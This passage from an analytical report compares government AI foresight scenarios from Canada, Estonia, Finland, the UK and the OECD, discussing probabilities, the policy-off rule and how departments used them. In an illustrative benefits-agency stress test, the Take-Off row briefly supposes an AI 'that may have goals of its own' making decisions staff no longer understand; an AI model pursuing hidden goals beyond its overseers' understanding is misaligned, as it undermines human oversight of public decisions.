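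The longest invented document is a letter dated 14 January 2035 from Trust Me Auto Insurance Corp. to a customer in Medicine Hat, Alberta. Between 2025 and 2033, the company used biometric data, social relationships and trips by other means of transport to set car insurance prices. After a class action, it admits that the system was discriminatory and offers the customer a refund of $8,634.74. It also promises outside audits and says it is deleting the data.

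The letter is a good way to present the subject because officials know how to read one. They can ask which regulator should have noticed the overcharging before 2033. The refund covers only the excess premiums, so the company has had an interest-free loan from its customers. Deleting the data protects the customer's privacy but could destroy the evidence he would need to check the refund.

However, the letter doesn't fit its scenario very well. Algorithms in the shadows is about people who feel powerless and can't hold anyone responsible, but in the letter a court case has identified the company, stopped the practice and produced an automatic refund for the customer. The landlord comic illustrates the scenario better. Vivid details in invented documents can support a different conclusion from the text beside them. Some details are also left unexplained. The smart glasses in the Toronto station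 show 19°C on 19 February, which would be extraordinarily warm today, but the caption doesn't mention it.

### Leaving the rate of progress in the background

All four Canadian scenarios assume that by the mid-2030s, robots are common and AI agents can handle errands, conversations and much office work. In one fictional news story, a faulty software update stops more than a million robots. No scenario includes AI that automates its own development or outperforms people at nearly everything, and in none does progress stop early enough to keep AI out of daily life. The federal government has covered the more extreme possibilities separately, in the Privy Council Office's workshop on national security.

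This approach lets officials discuss tenancy law or school cameras without first agreeing on when AGI will arrive. A Canadian government also has power over those subjects, unlike the speed of American research. The Dutch benefits scandal is the strongest argument for the approach, since a system far simpler than today's chatbots did enormous damage.

The disadvantage is that several of the problems depend on AI remaining unreliable for another decade. In one scene, a park sign warns visitors not to trust AI during a bear encounter because wrong advice has injured several people. Better models could make that sign unnecessary, but they would not necessarily help the woman looking for an apartment. Even if a more capable Landlord AI correctly identified the night visitor as her brother, landlords could still reject her because they preferred tenants without children. Officials should ask whether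 each scene would still happen if the AI made no mistakes. The problems that would remain probably need a law, while developers may solve some of the others themselves.

The lack of a specified rate of AI progress matters most for employment policy. In *Automation's ripples and riptides*, most people still have work in 2035, though much of it has become tedious. In two of GO-Science's scenarios, firms automate many remote jobs from 2029. A labour ministry that used only the Canadian scenarios could prepare well for burnout and retraining but be unprepared for mass unemployment.

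The set is more useful for testing Canada's plans for AI adoption. Only 12 percent of businesses reported using AI to produce goods and services in 2025, and the national strategy aims for 60 percent by 2034, according to the Public Policy Forum's *Six key takeaways from Canada's AI strategy*. In Automation's ripples and riptides, some firms keep bad systems because they have already spent so much on them, and others abandon AI after a scandal. Canada could reach 60 percent in that scenario with little gain in productivity, so the government would need to measure what firms achieve with AI as well as how many use it.

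The link between the foresight work and that strategy is unclear. The Government of Canada's *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* credits a task force of 28 experts and a public consultation that received more than 11,000 submissions. Outside government, Amell's *AI Safety, Cybersecurity, and Open Scholarship* discusses the 2025 report for researchers who work on open access to knowledge, which shows that people read the report but not that it changed policy.

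### Estonia's personal state

Estonia's Foresight Centre works for parliament. The *Foresight Act* (2016), published in the state gazette Riigi Teataja, places it under parliament's Chancellery and guarantees its independence. Few parliaments have such a research unit, according to the Inter-Parliamentary Union's *Future-focused research* (2025). The act defines foresight to include monitoring whether scenarios come true and adjusting them where necessary, which is sensible for AI scenarios because the technology changes so quickly.

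The centre has studied digital government for years. *Future of Public Sector Governance and Digitalization* (Kitsing, 2018) describes five scenarios the centre produced in 2018, including one with a "nightwatchman state" wary of too much digitalisation. Its more recent scenarios concern the "personal state", which uses data about each citizen to tailor services and benefits. Such a state might offer people a benefit before they apply for it, or identify those at risk of losing their jobs and suggest training.

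The centre's Kaupo Koppel explains the three scenarios in an article for parliament's journal, *Milline on personaalriigi tulevik Eestis?* (2025). Koppel lists inequality, the law, public finances and trust in the state as the four main influences on the scenarios. AI capability is not among them. The scenario names below come from the English summary, *What is the future of the personal state in Estonia?* (2025).

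| Scenario | Cause | What the state does | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Available solutions | Data leaks and misuse damage trust, and the law becomes stricter. | It analyses people's data to suggest benefits only if they consent. | Consent is hard to manage, and people with weak digital skills may miss out. |
| Limited resources | The national budget is in serious trouble. | It ties benefits to income per household member. | It saves less than it hoped, and payments rise and fall with irregular earnings. |
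| Data-based prevention | Inequality grows, and an ageing population has too few healthy years. | It uses data to prevent illness, job loss, early school leaving and debt. | Many people find this intrusive, and private ownership of the technology hides how it works. |

The Foresight Centre's scenarios use more figures than the Canadian ones. The Centre commissioned the consultancy Civitta and the think tank Praxis to estimate what changes to benefits would cost. Only about a third of eligible households apply for subsistence benefit, a payment for the poorest. If the state automatically identified every eligible household, the number receiving the benefit would rise from nearly 19,000 to 55,500, at an extra cost of €96.8 million. Tying benefits to income would save at most about €100 million a year. A finance ministry that expects automation to save money could therefore find that paying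 people what the law already promises them uses up nearly the whole saving.

The centre also surveyed the public and found that 71 percent considered personal advice acceptable, but only 30 percent accepted automatic decisions based on data. Seventy-eight percent were willing to share their data if it brought them a clear personal benefit, and 34 percent if it reduced the state's costs. The government in the Limited resources scenario would therefore be asking for people's data for one of the reasons they like least.

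In the Data-based prevention scenario, citizens can see which data the state uses and forbid its use. But the state has bought much of the technology from private developers whose intellectual property rights prevent it from publishing how the systems work. A citizen could find out that an agency had used her school records, but not how they affected its decision. Koppel's warning that technical possibility should not become a goal in itself applies equally to buying such systems.

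The Foresight Centre has a direct route to lawmakers through a competitiveness council under parliament's economic affairs committee. Russo reports for the OECD that the centre and the council's joint work has drawn attention to skill shortages, bureaucracy and the need for wider digitalisation. A short report from the centre, also connected to the council, warned in June 2026 that Estonian firms might use AI only for isolated tasks. According to AM's *Raport hoiatab* (2026), automation raises productivity by an average of 6 to 9 percent. Where firms also reorganise their work, the gain is 19 percent in manufacturing and 23 percent in knowledge-intensive services.

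These figures cast doubt on the Estonian government's aim of doubling labour productivity by 2035 through its Eesti.ai programme (Gołębiowska, 2026, *Eesti.ai*). Much better AI might produce larger gains than past automation did, but the Foresight Centre's scenarios can't show whether that is plausible, because they don't include AI capability as a variable. To assess that, Estonia would need to draw on the OECD's scenarios.

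### Finland's many foresight bodies

Finland divides foresight work among parliament's Committee for the Future, the public innovation fund Sitra, the ministries and several networks. The government submits a Report on the Future to parliament every electoral term. EPTA's *Developing Foresight-Based Systems* calls these reports "very influential", though a specific decision they influenced would be better evidence of this than their reputation.

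Finland's ministries wrote the country's latest report on the future together so that the whole government could use the same picture of the world, according to the Finnish Government's *Part 1 of the Government Report on the Future* (2025). Its four scenarios for 2045 range from global cooperation to the collapse of NATO and the EU, according to a news summary by illuminem. The scenarios are general, and AI is one subject among many.

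Sitra's approach is closer to Canada's. Its *Teknologian tulevaisuuskuvat 2050* (2026) presents three scenarios about people's relationship with technology and its effects on everyday life. The scenarios draw on existing research and futures reports, and are part of a larger project in which public officials and experts work together on future problems. In its overview of long-term trends, *Artificial intelligence is transforming the foundations of society*, Sitra expresses concern about institutions that produce and use knowledge, such as research and education. A school system is a good subject for a scenario that extends to 2050, since children who start school now will be in their thirties by then. However, such a long horizon makes it much harder to say anything definite about the AI they will use.

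The Committee for the Future has tried using AI to do foresight work. *Societal transformations 2026* (Björkroth, Linturi et al., 2026) identifies 100 radical technologies that could arrive by 2045 and examines their possible effects on society. Using AI this way could help a small team cover far more material than it could read. But a model trained on other people's forecasts may mostly repeat them, so the committee should check which of the 100 technologies its human experts would have missed.

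Traficom's *Cybersecurity Scenarios 2035* (2026) is the Finnish scenario set best suited to immediate use, though it covers a narrower subject. Traficom, the national transport and communications agency, developed it over about a year and a half with more than 200 experts. It comes with tools for emergency planning, and Traficom encourages organisations to add details for their own sectors. A hospital or power company could start with these scenarios and then use the OECD's capability levels to decide how strong an attacker's AI might be.

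### Foreign models, small languages and small teams

Canada's scenarios treat dependence mainly as a problem of a few powerful companies. In the news story, a million robots stop because dozens of manufacturers rely on one supplier, Spacia. Estonia's worry about hidden technology is also about private ownership. Neither country's scenarios distinguish domestic suppliers from foreign ones, although the difference matters in a crisis. An Estonian court could order an Estonian company to reveal how its system works, but a foreign company might leave such a small market rather than comply. Officials could test this by running each scene twice, once with a local supplier and once with an American one, as in CFG's Big AI.

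Small models that run on local devices could reduce this dependence, but they would be harder to regulate. A government that wants to use them also needs suitable data. Uku Varblane, the Foresight Centre's head of research, told AM that Estonia doesn't have enough digital data for training AI. This shortage is probably a greater handicap for a country whose language has few speakers, because it can't rely on material that others have produced.

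Language has only a minor place in the scenarios. Policy Horizons Canada suggests that AI could help people who face language barriers but could also make everyone's language simpler and more uniform over time. None of Koppel's three scenarios depends on how well AI works in Estonian. That is a serious omission for a state planning to give personal advice through AI, since a system that misunderstood an older person's description of an illness might offer the wrong service. Koppel's full article is in Estonian and Sitra's report is in Finnish, so other governments are less likely to learn from them than from Canada's foresight work, which is published in English and French.

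Team size helps to explain the differences in method. Policy Horizons Canada names a project team of seven, including its director general, and thanks 17 other people for their support. A team that size can write convincing scenes but would struggle to also model a national benefits system. Estonia's Foresight Centre bought modelling expertise from Civitta, Praxis and the University of Tartu, and Traficom drew on hundreds of outside specialists. For a small government with money for only one large study, the Estonian approach of buying that expertise is better, because officials can quickly write fictional scenes themselves but need modelling to estimate how many families would claim a benefit.

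## Why the sets give no probabilities and leave out government action

Most scenario writers decline to say which future is most likely, although a ministry that can fund only one AI programme needs some idea of this. GO-Science also wrote its scenarios as though the British government would take no new action, whatever happened. Both decisions were deliberate and can change which policies look sensible.

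### The reasons for leaving out probabilities

GO-Science put likelihood outside the scope of its 2026 report. That fits its view that probabilities work for risks but not for deep uncertainty, where people can't list all the possible outcomes.

Hobbs and colleagues argue more modestly that AI's future is too uncertain for accurate probabilities. The specialists they asked to predict AI's level of performance by 2030 had little confidence in their answers. But low confidence is a reason to give rough probabilities rather than none. Someone who can't choose between four outcomes can give each about 25 percent, and a minister would then at least know not to plan for only one of them.

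At RAND, Pavel and colleagues chose their scenarios for impact rather than likelihood. A stronger reason for leaving out probabilities is how writers build scenarios. Probabilities add up to 100 percent only if the outcomes exclude one another and cover every possibility. The OECD group's co-chairs originally proposed mutually exclusive scenarios, but Hobbs and colleagues don't claim to cover every possibility. GO-Science expects the real future to combine elements of all five of its scenarios, or to move from one to another.

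Adding detail also makes a whole scenario less likely to come true. If each of the six scores in a British scenario independently had a 70 percent chance of being right, the chance that all six were right would be 0.7⁶, or about 12 percent. The scores depend on one another, so the real figure would differ, but a probability for a whole scenario would still partly reflect how many details its author had included.

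These objections don't rule out probabilities for a single feature, such as whether AI progress slows. Scenario writers already make such judgements in words. GO-Science expects a few companies to keep dominating frontier AI until 2030, which implies that the Open Frontier scenario, where many companies and countries compete, is less likely than not. In *AI National Security Scenarios*, the Canadian organisers ask readers to set aside what is most likely, but then describe a stall in AI progress as unlikely. One reader may take "unlikely" to mean 5 percent and another 40 percent, so a number would be clearer.

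### How probabilities can reverse a decision

Suppose the British government can afford one of two policies. Job-loss insurance would support and retrain people who lose their jobs to AI. Adoption grants would help hesitant firms start using AI. The table gives invented net benefits in billions of pounds.

| Scenario | Job-loss insurance | Adoption grants |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | −2 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 2 |
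| Augmented Growth | 0 | 4 |
| Transformation Economy | 6 | −2 |
| Take-Off | 5 | −2 |
| **Average with 20% on each** | **2** | **1** |
| **Average with 60% on Slow Burn and 10% on each of the others** | **0** | **2** |

If the scenarios are equally likely, insurance is better by £1 billion, but if Slow Burn has a 60 percent chance, grants are better by £2 billion. A minister who only wanted to avoid the worst result couldn't choose between them, because either policy could lose £2 billion.

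The minister needs only a rough forecast to choose between insurance and grants. If Slow Burn has probability *p* and the other four scenarios share the rest equally, insurance is worth 3 − 5*p* on average and grants are worth 0.5 + 2.5*p*. The two are equal when *p* is one third, so the minister only has to judge whether Slow Burn is more or less likely than that, which is much easier than deciding between 45 and 50 percent.

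Officials who refuse to assign probabilities may still use them without noticing. If they judge a plan by the number of scenarios in which it succeeds, they treat all five as equally likely.

### Combining scenarios with forecasts

In *A Better Crystal Ball*, Scoblic and Tetlock (2020) propose using scenarios to imagine distant futures and using short-term forecasts to judge which one is approaching. They warn that people easily mistake a plausible story for a probable one. For example, people may think a war with China that starts in the Taiwan Strait is more likely than a war with China from any cause, which is impossible because the second includes the first.

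Tetlock had tested forecasters in a tournament run by an American intelligence research agency. Participants estimated the chances of precisely defined events, such as the euro falling below $1.20 within a year. His best performers scored 30 percent better than CIA analysts with access to classified information. But even the best forecasters do little better than guessing about events three to five years away. The latest British scenarios were published four and a half years before the end of 2030, so asking forecasters to choose among them directly would probably not work.

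Scoblic and Tetlock instead recommend clusters of short-term questions, each clear enough that someone who could see the future could answer it without asking what it meant. "Will AI disappoint businesses?" is too vague, but "Will AI use among American firms grow more slowly in 2027 than in 2026?" is clear enough if the forecasters name the survey they will use to settle it.

Suppose the government gives Slow Burn a 20 percent chance. It thinks such a slowdown in AI use has a 60 percent chance of happening if the world is heading for Slow Burn, and a 15 percent chance if it is heading for any of the other four. If the slowdown then happens, the new probability of Slow Burn is:

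(0.20 × 0.60) ÷ (0.20 × 0.60 + 0.80 × 0.15) = 50 percent

This is above one third, so the government in the example should switch from insurance to grants. In practice, it shouldn't rely on one answer. Scoblic and Tetlock want each cluster to contain varied questions so that a single misleading sign doesn't determine the policy.

The British scenarios are awkward to use this way because their dated turning points come in 2028 or later. Rapid AI progress throughout 2027 could lead to either Slow Burn or Take-Off. Forecasters would learn more from the gap between open and closed models, which is 18 months in Transformation Economy and very small in Open Frontier.

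RAND, which published its eight AGI scenarios without probabilities, has since helped develop an approach that combines scenarios with forecasts. *Integrated Strategic Forecasting* (Agachi, Pasternak Jørgensen and Hickman, 2026) describes a method in which a team first agrees on the subject and the people involved. The team then writes scenarios, breaks them down into observable signs and turns those signs into forecasting questions. It arranges the questions by the developments they track, uses the forecasts to update the scenarios, briefs policymakers and repeats the process.

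The team prioritises questions whose answers would be most useful for the decision. In the example above, raising the probability of Slow Burn from 20 to 30 percent would not change the choice, so a question whose answer could raise it no further would be a poor use of forecasters' time.

Critics of the original proposal doubted that it could handle deep uncertainty. *Can We Reconcile Narrativist and Probabilistic Modes of Thinking?* (Tetlock and Scoblic, 2021) replies to six commentaries that the journal *Foresight* published on the proposal. According to its abstract, several of the commentaries argued that uncertainty, unlike risk, may be impossible to quantify. Two dealt with finance and supply planning, where forecasters can learn from long records of similar events, but no such record exists for AGI.

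The critics' objection is convincing for a complete story about AGI, but much weaker for a question about next year's chip exports. A bigger weakness is that the tournament tested short-term forecasts, and Scoblic and Tetlock cite no trial in which clusters of questions led a government to a better long-term policy. They argue that the main obstacle is organisational, because daily business takes up leaders' attention. A department could easily try a small cluster alongside its existing scenarios.

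### Canada's ranking of 35 disruptions

Government foresight units can ask about likelihood, as Policy Horizons Canada did for *Disruptions on the Horizon* (2024). About 500 officials, foresight experts and other stakeholders assessed 35 events that could disrupt Canadian society. They rated each event's likelihood and impact from 1 to 5, estimated when it could happen, and chose which other events it would make more likely.

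"Artificial intelligence runs wild" came sixth overall. In this scenario, AI spreads faster than society can adapt, and its use is not widely understood. Respondents placed it tenth for likelihood and outside the top ten for impact, and expected it in about six years, or around 2030. It ranked higher when the unit combined the two ratings because many of the events above it on one list ranked low on the other. World war, for example, came first for impact but missed the overall top ten.

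The ranking lets a government compare AI with its other problems. The British and OECD scenarios don't show a cabinet whether AI deserves more attention than hospitals, but the Canadian respondents ranked AI sixth, three places above the collapse of healthcare systems. They also ranked separately some dangers that AI could worsen. An inability to tell truth from falsehood came first, only three years away, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure came fourth. AI's sixth place therefore understates how much the respondents worried about its effects.

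However, the ratings can't replace the probabilities in the insurance example. A score of 4 doesn't mean an event is twice as likely as one with a score of 2. Respondents gave the timing separately, so it isn't clear whether a high likelihood score means "by 2030" or "eventually". The description of AI running wild is also too vague for anyone to tell whether it has come true, since many people would have said in 2024 that society was already failing to keep up.

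Policy Horizons Canada didn't fully trust the survey results either. It added eight "underanticipated" disruptions, including world war and the failure of antibiotics, that it thought deserved more attention than the survey suggested. It explained that people sometimes consider a disaster improbable because they find it too hard to imagine. The correction is sensible, and the unit published the survey results alongside it, so readers can see where the unit and the respondents disagreed.

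### Why the government's response stays out

Officials test a policy by comparing a world that has it with a world that doesn't. Suppose a scenario for 2030 already includes a British retraining scheme, and unemployment is moderate. An official deciding whether to create the scheme can't use this scenario to test it, because the scheme is already there and the moderate unemployment only reflects the writer's belief that retraining works. A drug trial would have the same problem if the doctors gave the drug to the control group.

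In RAND's New '90s scenario, Washington controls AI development. American officials can therefore use it to explore what might follow from central control, but not to decide whether central control is better than leaving the companies alone.

GO-Science avoided the problem by writing its scenarios "policy-off", which means they leave out new government decisions. Existing British rules still seem to apply, such as the welfare and planning systems in the Transformation Economy scenario.

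### What the rule costs

GO-Science left government action out of its 2023 scenarios, though it acknowledged that it was "implausible to imagine the UK government does nothing" before 2030. The scenarios are therefore probably worse than the future Britain will get, even apart from GO-Science's decision to leave out benign ones. But a government can also make things worse, for instance by subsidising automation just before mass job losses.

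The rule can also exaggerate what a policy would achieve. Suppose a new retraining scheme would put 100,000 people back to work in a policy-off scenario. If ministers would otherwise have taken smaller steps that put 60,000 of those people back to work, the scheme adds only 40,000. A treasury should therefore test an expensive policy against both no new action and the cheaper measures that ministers would probably take anyway.

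A more serious problem is that voters can't get what they want. In Transformation Economy, AI has become the decisive political issue, with large protests and populist parties campaigning against it, yet adoption still has the highest possible score. In a democracy, an issue that important would normally lead to new laws or a new government. Britain must hold a general election by August 2029, the year firms in this scenario start automating large numbers of jobs.

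Public opinion can affect adoption without a new law. GO-Science's 2023 report gives the example of genetically modified crops, which Britain has used less than other parts of the world, partly because of public hostility in the 1990s. Slow Burn includes this kind of resistance, and the 2023 set also has a "wildcard" in which a movement tries to opt out of AI services. The policy-off rule allows scenarios to include people refusing to use AI, but not parliament restricting it for everyone.

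Officials could restore this possibility by adding a political reaction other than the policy they want to test. For example, a department testing job-loss insurance could rerun Transformation Economy with a two-year ban on employers replacing staff with AI. If few people would then claim the insurance, the department would know that its value depends on parliament not passing such a ban.

### Where the rule bends

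The policy-off rule applies only to Britain. The American government uses various powers to influence its AI companies in Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, and the American and Chinese governments both go much further in Take-Off. Limiting the rule to Britain is reasonable, because British officials need to test their plans against decisions they can't control, but it also makes Britain look more passive than it would be. In Take-Off, Britain loses influence while the other two governments act, and readers can't tell how much of that loss comes from the rule.

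Augmented Growth, the most hopeful scenario in the set, also depends partly on British government action, which the rule excludes. The allies that agree on safety standards include the Five Eyes countries, among them Britain, so the British government must have approved the standards. AI has also transformed public services and improved access to healthcare, which in Britain would require many decisions by ministers and the National Health Service. An official who wants to use the scenario to test whether Britain should join an international agreement on AI safety would first have to remove Britain from the agreement it already contains.

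Leaving out government action also makes it harder to add probabilities. Forecasters would have to estimate how likely each scenario would be if Britain did nothing until 2030, which nobody expects, and nobody could check those estimates once the government acted. The problem is much smaller for AI capability, over which Britain has little influence. Experts at the OECD's meeting in March 2025 also thought that frontier AI's capabilities might be easier to predict than its use or its effects on society. GO-Science could therefore publish probabilities for its three capability trajectories without having to give one for British unemployment.

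## What officials did with the scenarios

In both 2023 and 2026, GO-Science recommended the same three exercises for testing and developing policies with its scenarios. It is much harder to establish how often officials have carried them out, or whether any policy changed as a result.

### The three exercises

| Exercise | What officials start with | What they do | What they should end up with |
|---|---|---|---|
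| Backcasting | The future they want for AI in 2030, or a list of outcomes to aim for in every scenario | Work backwards to the present, and separate the steps Britain controls from those it can only influence | A shared vision and a roadmap |
| Stress-testing | A proposed policy and all five scenarios | Ask what would help or hinder the policy in each scenario, who would gain or lose, and what to start, stop or change now | A stronger policy with clear assumptions and points at which to adapt it |
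| Testing against shocks | A plan and an unexpected event | Ask whether the event makes some scenarios more likely, and which preparations would limit the damage | A list of weak points and contingency plans |

GO-Science describes three kinds of shock. A policy that everyone expected to work could fail, as when safety checks can't cover everything a general-purpose system does. A trend could end, such as big technology companies quickly catching up with any rival that gets ahead. Or something unexpected could happen, such as the whole industry supporting safety standards. The Augmented Growth scenario already comes fairly close to that, so a team would learn more by trying this shock in one of the other scenarios.

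GO-Science also asks officials what signs would tell them which future was approaching, but leaves them to identify those signs. In 2023 its head, the chief scientific adviser Angela McLean, told a House of Lords committee that no such warning signs existed for catastrophic AI risks. She said she could spell out every step from one case of swine flu to a pandemic, but that nobody could yet do the same for an AI catastrophe (Communications and Digital Committee, *Corrected oral evidence*, 2023).

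### One policy in five futures

The following stress test is an illustration with invented figures. A benefits agency has 3,000 caseworkers, who each decide 100 claims a month, or 300,000 in total. It plans to give half the claims to AI agents from an American supplier by 2030 and keep only 1,500 caseworkers. That is exactly enough people to decide the other 150,000, if the number of claims stays the same and the AI needs no help.

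| Scenario | What happens | Result for the agency |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | The AI is unreliable, and caseworkers have to redo a third of its claims. | Staff have 50,000 extra claims a month, so the agency is 500 caseworkers short. |
| Open Frontier | Layoffs raise the number of claims by 10 percent, and cyberattacks sometimes shut down the AI. | The agency is 150 caseworkers short in a normal month. During an outage, staff can handle fewer than half the claims. |
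| Augmented Growth | The AI is reliable, but a caseworker must check each of its decisions, which takes a fifth as long as making one. | The checks need 300 more caseworkers. |
| Transformation Economy | Mass unemployment raises the number of claims by half, and the AI is good enough to take two-thirds of them. | The agency has enough staff. The AI handles twice as many claims as planned, so a supplier that charges per claim doubles its bill just as tax revenue falls. |
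| Take-Off | Claims rise even further, and the AI seems able to handle them all. | Staff approve decisions they no longer understand, made by a system that may have goals of its own. |

The biggest staff shortage comes in Slow Burn, the scenario that looks least threatening. The agency could avoid it by cutting jobs in stages, and only after measuring how many of the AI's decisions caseworkers have to redo. Staged cuts would also help in Open Frontier and Augmented Growth, and in Take-Off they would keep some staff who still knew how to decide claims. They would not limit the bill in Transformation Economy, where the agency needs a price cap in the contract. A right to change suppliers would be most valuable in Open Frontier, where cheap open models can do most of the work.

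With backcasting, the same agency would start from a goal, such as paying every eligible person within a week. It might then find that the main cause of delay was missing information from employers, which AI agents wouldn't fix. Stress-testing can improve a plan, but officials who start with the plan may never ask whether they need it.

For a shock test, the agency could suppose that its supplier left Britain at a month's notice. With 1,500 caseworkers and 300,000 claims, half the claimants would have to wait. The agency might then decide to keep a list of former caseworkers willing to return, which would be useful whatever caused the outage.

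### The health department's version

The most detailed account of the scenarios in use comes from the Department of Health and Social Care (DHSC), which adapted them for a study of AI in health and care. DHSC used Augmented Growth, a scenario that wasn't in the 2023 set, and GO-Science published the case study alongside the new scenarios, so DHSC must have been working with the new scenarios before they came out.

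DHSC treated high AI capability as a baseline. It reasoned that its strategic question was how Britain would use advanced AI, govern it and gain from it, and not whether such AI would exist. It then gave four of the other uncertainties a new meaning:

- **Access** became a question about whether the health system has the infrastructure and skills to use AI on a large scale, and whom it would then depend on.
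- **Security** became a question about whether regulation can manage the risks without making Britain less competitive.
- **Adoption** became a question about how deeply AI becomes part of the system, and whether Britain develops its own abilities or gets locked in to a supplier's platform.
- **Global cooperation** became a question about whether Britain builds or buys its AI, and how much say it has over international standards.

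The list omits labour displacement, although DHSC looked at the health workforce separately. Global cooperation changed the most. GO-Science's axis runs from conflict to shared rules, while DHSC's version is largely about procurement. That suits a department that buys a lot of technology and negotiates few treaties, but officials using it could easily overlook a war that cut off the chip supply.

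The department chose Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, and extended each further into the future to create more extreme conditions. It compared them under eight headings. Three were strategic: readiness, value and sovereignty, and competitive position. The other five were the health system, the care system, patients' experience, the workforce and equity.

DHSC then interviewed clinicians, regulators, academics, officials and people from the AI sector. It asked them whether the scenarios were credible and complete, and what opportunities and threats each might bring. Its team anonymised the transcripts, labelled passages by theme to compare them, and used the results to improve the scenarios. This is more careful than a single workshop, where a few confident speakers can determine the conclusions.

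### What DHSC gained and lost by dropping slow progress

Leaving out Slow Burn and Open Frontier cut the number of assessments from 40 to 24, since each scenario had to be assessed under eight headings. It also let interviewees spend their time on hospitals and care homes instead of arguing about how fast AI would improve. The baseline is a weaker assumption than it sounds, because AI improves in all five scenarios.

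AI in the two slow scenarios still needs people to step in from time to time, which matters a great deal in a hospital. A British medical degree usually takes five years. If the government cut medical school places in 2026 because it expected AI to do more of the work, the health service would have fewer new doctors from 2031 and could not train replacements quickly. Slow Burn also includes a wave of start-up failures, which could leave hospitals with software that nobody maintains.

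Open Frontier was probably the greater loss. DHSC wanted to know about supplier lock-in and whether Britain should build or buy, and this scenario makes it easiest for organisations to adapt cheap, capable models for themselves. American companies lead in all three scenarios DHSC kept, so the department had no good comparison for judging what independence from them would be worth, or how many more cyberattacks might come with it.

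The choice also left little variation in adoption, which is high in all three scenarios even though DHSC had listed it as an uncertainty. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), medical AI that matches human accuracy in research often needs another three to five years for regulatory approval, clinical integration and training doctors. When DHSC rewrote the adoption question, it could have added a scenario in which hospitals are slow to use excellent AI.

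Capability still varied, because Take-Off has much stronger AI than the other two scenarios. DHSC had therefore removed only the lower end of the range, which it could restore with little extra work by testing its finished recommendations against Slow Burn and Open Frontier.

The published account describes the method but doesn't name a strategy DHSC tested, a weakness it found or a decision it changed. It is good evidence that one department took the scenarios seriously, but not that they influenced health policy.

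### The 2023 summit and the permanent secretaries

DSIT wrote its discussion paper to inform the AI Safety Summit of November 2023 and included short versions of the first British scenarios in an annex by GO-Science. McLean described the main paper to the Lords as a "call to arms" and the annex as "honest brokerage", because the annex set out the experts' disagreements without taking sides.

It is hard to attribute any result of the summit to the scenarios. The British government announced the AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, at the summit, but the institute grew out of an existing taskforce. An international report on the science of AI risks was also commissioned there, but that would have been a natural step even without scenarios for 2030.

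McLean's team first tried out the scenarios on Friday 24 November, about three weeks after the summit. The participants were permanent secretaries, the civil servants who run government departments, and they had set the day aside to think about AI. McLean told the Communications and Digital Committee that the Wild West scenario had probably challenged them most. A government can put pressure on four or five big companies, but this scenario has what McLean called "an anthill" of providers. One participant thought the market would sort everything out, while another wanted regulators to design AI systems to regulate the AI.

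McLean's least favourite scenario was AI Disappoints, in which officials "have to go back to Excel spreadsheets and Google", but members of the public had liked it best. The difference matters because backcasting starts from a preferred future. If only senior officials and scientists choose that future, it may be one that many citizens don't want.

In the session, the scenarios got busy people to disagree productively. McLean called it "just the start" and hoped to use the scenarios across Whitehall over the following year. She reported no decision resulting from the session, which is unsurprising for a first run-through.

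### The OECD scenarios in the International AI Safety Report

The scientific report that the summit commissioned became the International AI Safety Report, and its second edition contains the OECD's four scenarios. The agenda for the OECD expert group's November 2024 meeting had already included a presentation on the first version of the report, according to the OECD (2025). The second edition and the OECD's own paper both came out on 3 February 2026.

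The *International AI Safety Report 2026* compares the AI of 2030 to a useful assistant if progress slows, an expert collaborator if it continues and a human-level remote worker if it accelerates. These comparisons are easier to remember than the OECD's nine scores, but the report omits those scores and the eight variants, so a ministry studying a particular occupation would still need the OECD's paper.

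The report uses the scenarios to argue for contingency planning. It warns that governments could underestimate new capabilities, or overreact to technical advances that never become practical. Because the evidence is too weak to rule out either mistake, the report calls contingency planning across several scenarios "essential".

This is the clearest documented case of one official body using another's AI scenarios. The OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025* says the scenarios "contributed empirical foresight to the safety assessment". They did contribute foresight, but "empirical" overstates their basis, because the evidence could not distinguish between the four futures. They also appear in the discussion of future capabilities, before the chapter that assesses the risks.

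The report gave the scenarios a much larger audience than a working paper normally gets. More than 100 experts contributed, more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers, and the findings were due to inform a summit in India later that month, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). The Australian government's *International AI safety report 2026* says that AI progress could slow or plateau before 2030, among other possibilities, and that the report makes no specific policy recommendations.

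### Were the British scenarios "used widely across government"?

GO-Science makes this claim about its 2023 set and adds that the scenarios are "in regular demand". McLean writes in the foreword that departments have used them to stress-test policies. But GO-Science doesn't say how many workshops were held or list the policies, and its one detailed example is DHSC, which used the new set.

The departments that joined the 2026 workshops helped write the scenarios, but their participation doesn't show that they used them. The Global Government Forum article repeats the recommended exercises but doesn't name any department that had done one.

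In answers to parliament, ministers have pointed to the AI Security Institute as a source of evidence, rather than to the scenarios. Kanishka Narayan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer about AGI and superintelligence, told MPs that the institute's role was to build an evidence base on the risks. Six weeks later Narayan (2026), in another written answer also titled *Artificial Intelligence*, referred to the institute again when asked how the government had assessed AI's risks and its effects on society. The institute is a sensible authority on what current models can do, but less obviously on AI's effects on society, which the scenarios cover more fully. It helped write the 2026 scenarios, so its advice to ministers may draw on them indirectly.

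DSIT also paid for separate scenarios. For *AI Skills for Life and Work* (Seaman, Bellamy and Radukic, 2026), the research company Ipsos spent about 13.5 hours with 45 members of the public, discussing AI at home, in leisure, travel, education, healthcare and work over the next two, five and ten years. The wider project ran from November 2023 to March 2025, when the full GO-Science report was still unpublished. Its questions were more detailed than GO-Science's, which may have justified a separate set. Still, the decision to commission one suggests that the British scenarios were not yet the common starting point GO-Science wanted, even in the department most concerned with AI.

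The claim may still be true. Officials' advice to ministers is usually confidential, and a team could easily have used the scenarios without telling anyone outside its department. Many departments have their own futures teams, according to GO-Science's *Futures, Foresight and Emerging Technologies*, and GO-Science offers in-depth support only to some priority projects, so it may not know about every use. At most, the evidence shows that senior officials from several departments have discussed the scenarios and that one department has adapted them in depth. GO-Science has not identified a policy that changed because of them.

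### What evidence of influence would look like

GO-Science's *Foresight projects* lists having a clear customer within government as one criterion for choosing a topic. GO-Science could ask that customer, a year after publication, what it had done with the results.

Convincing evidence that officials used a scenario would include two dated versions of a plan. In the benefits example, the agency's first business case would cut 1,500 jobs by 2030. The second, written after the workshop, would make the cuts in stages, cite the shortage in Slow Burn as the reason, and set the error rate at which the cuts must stop. The minutes would show who approved the change, and the budget would show that the agency had kept the money for the extra staff. Without the second version, an outsider could tell only that some officials had attended a workshop.

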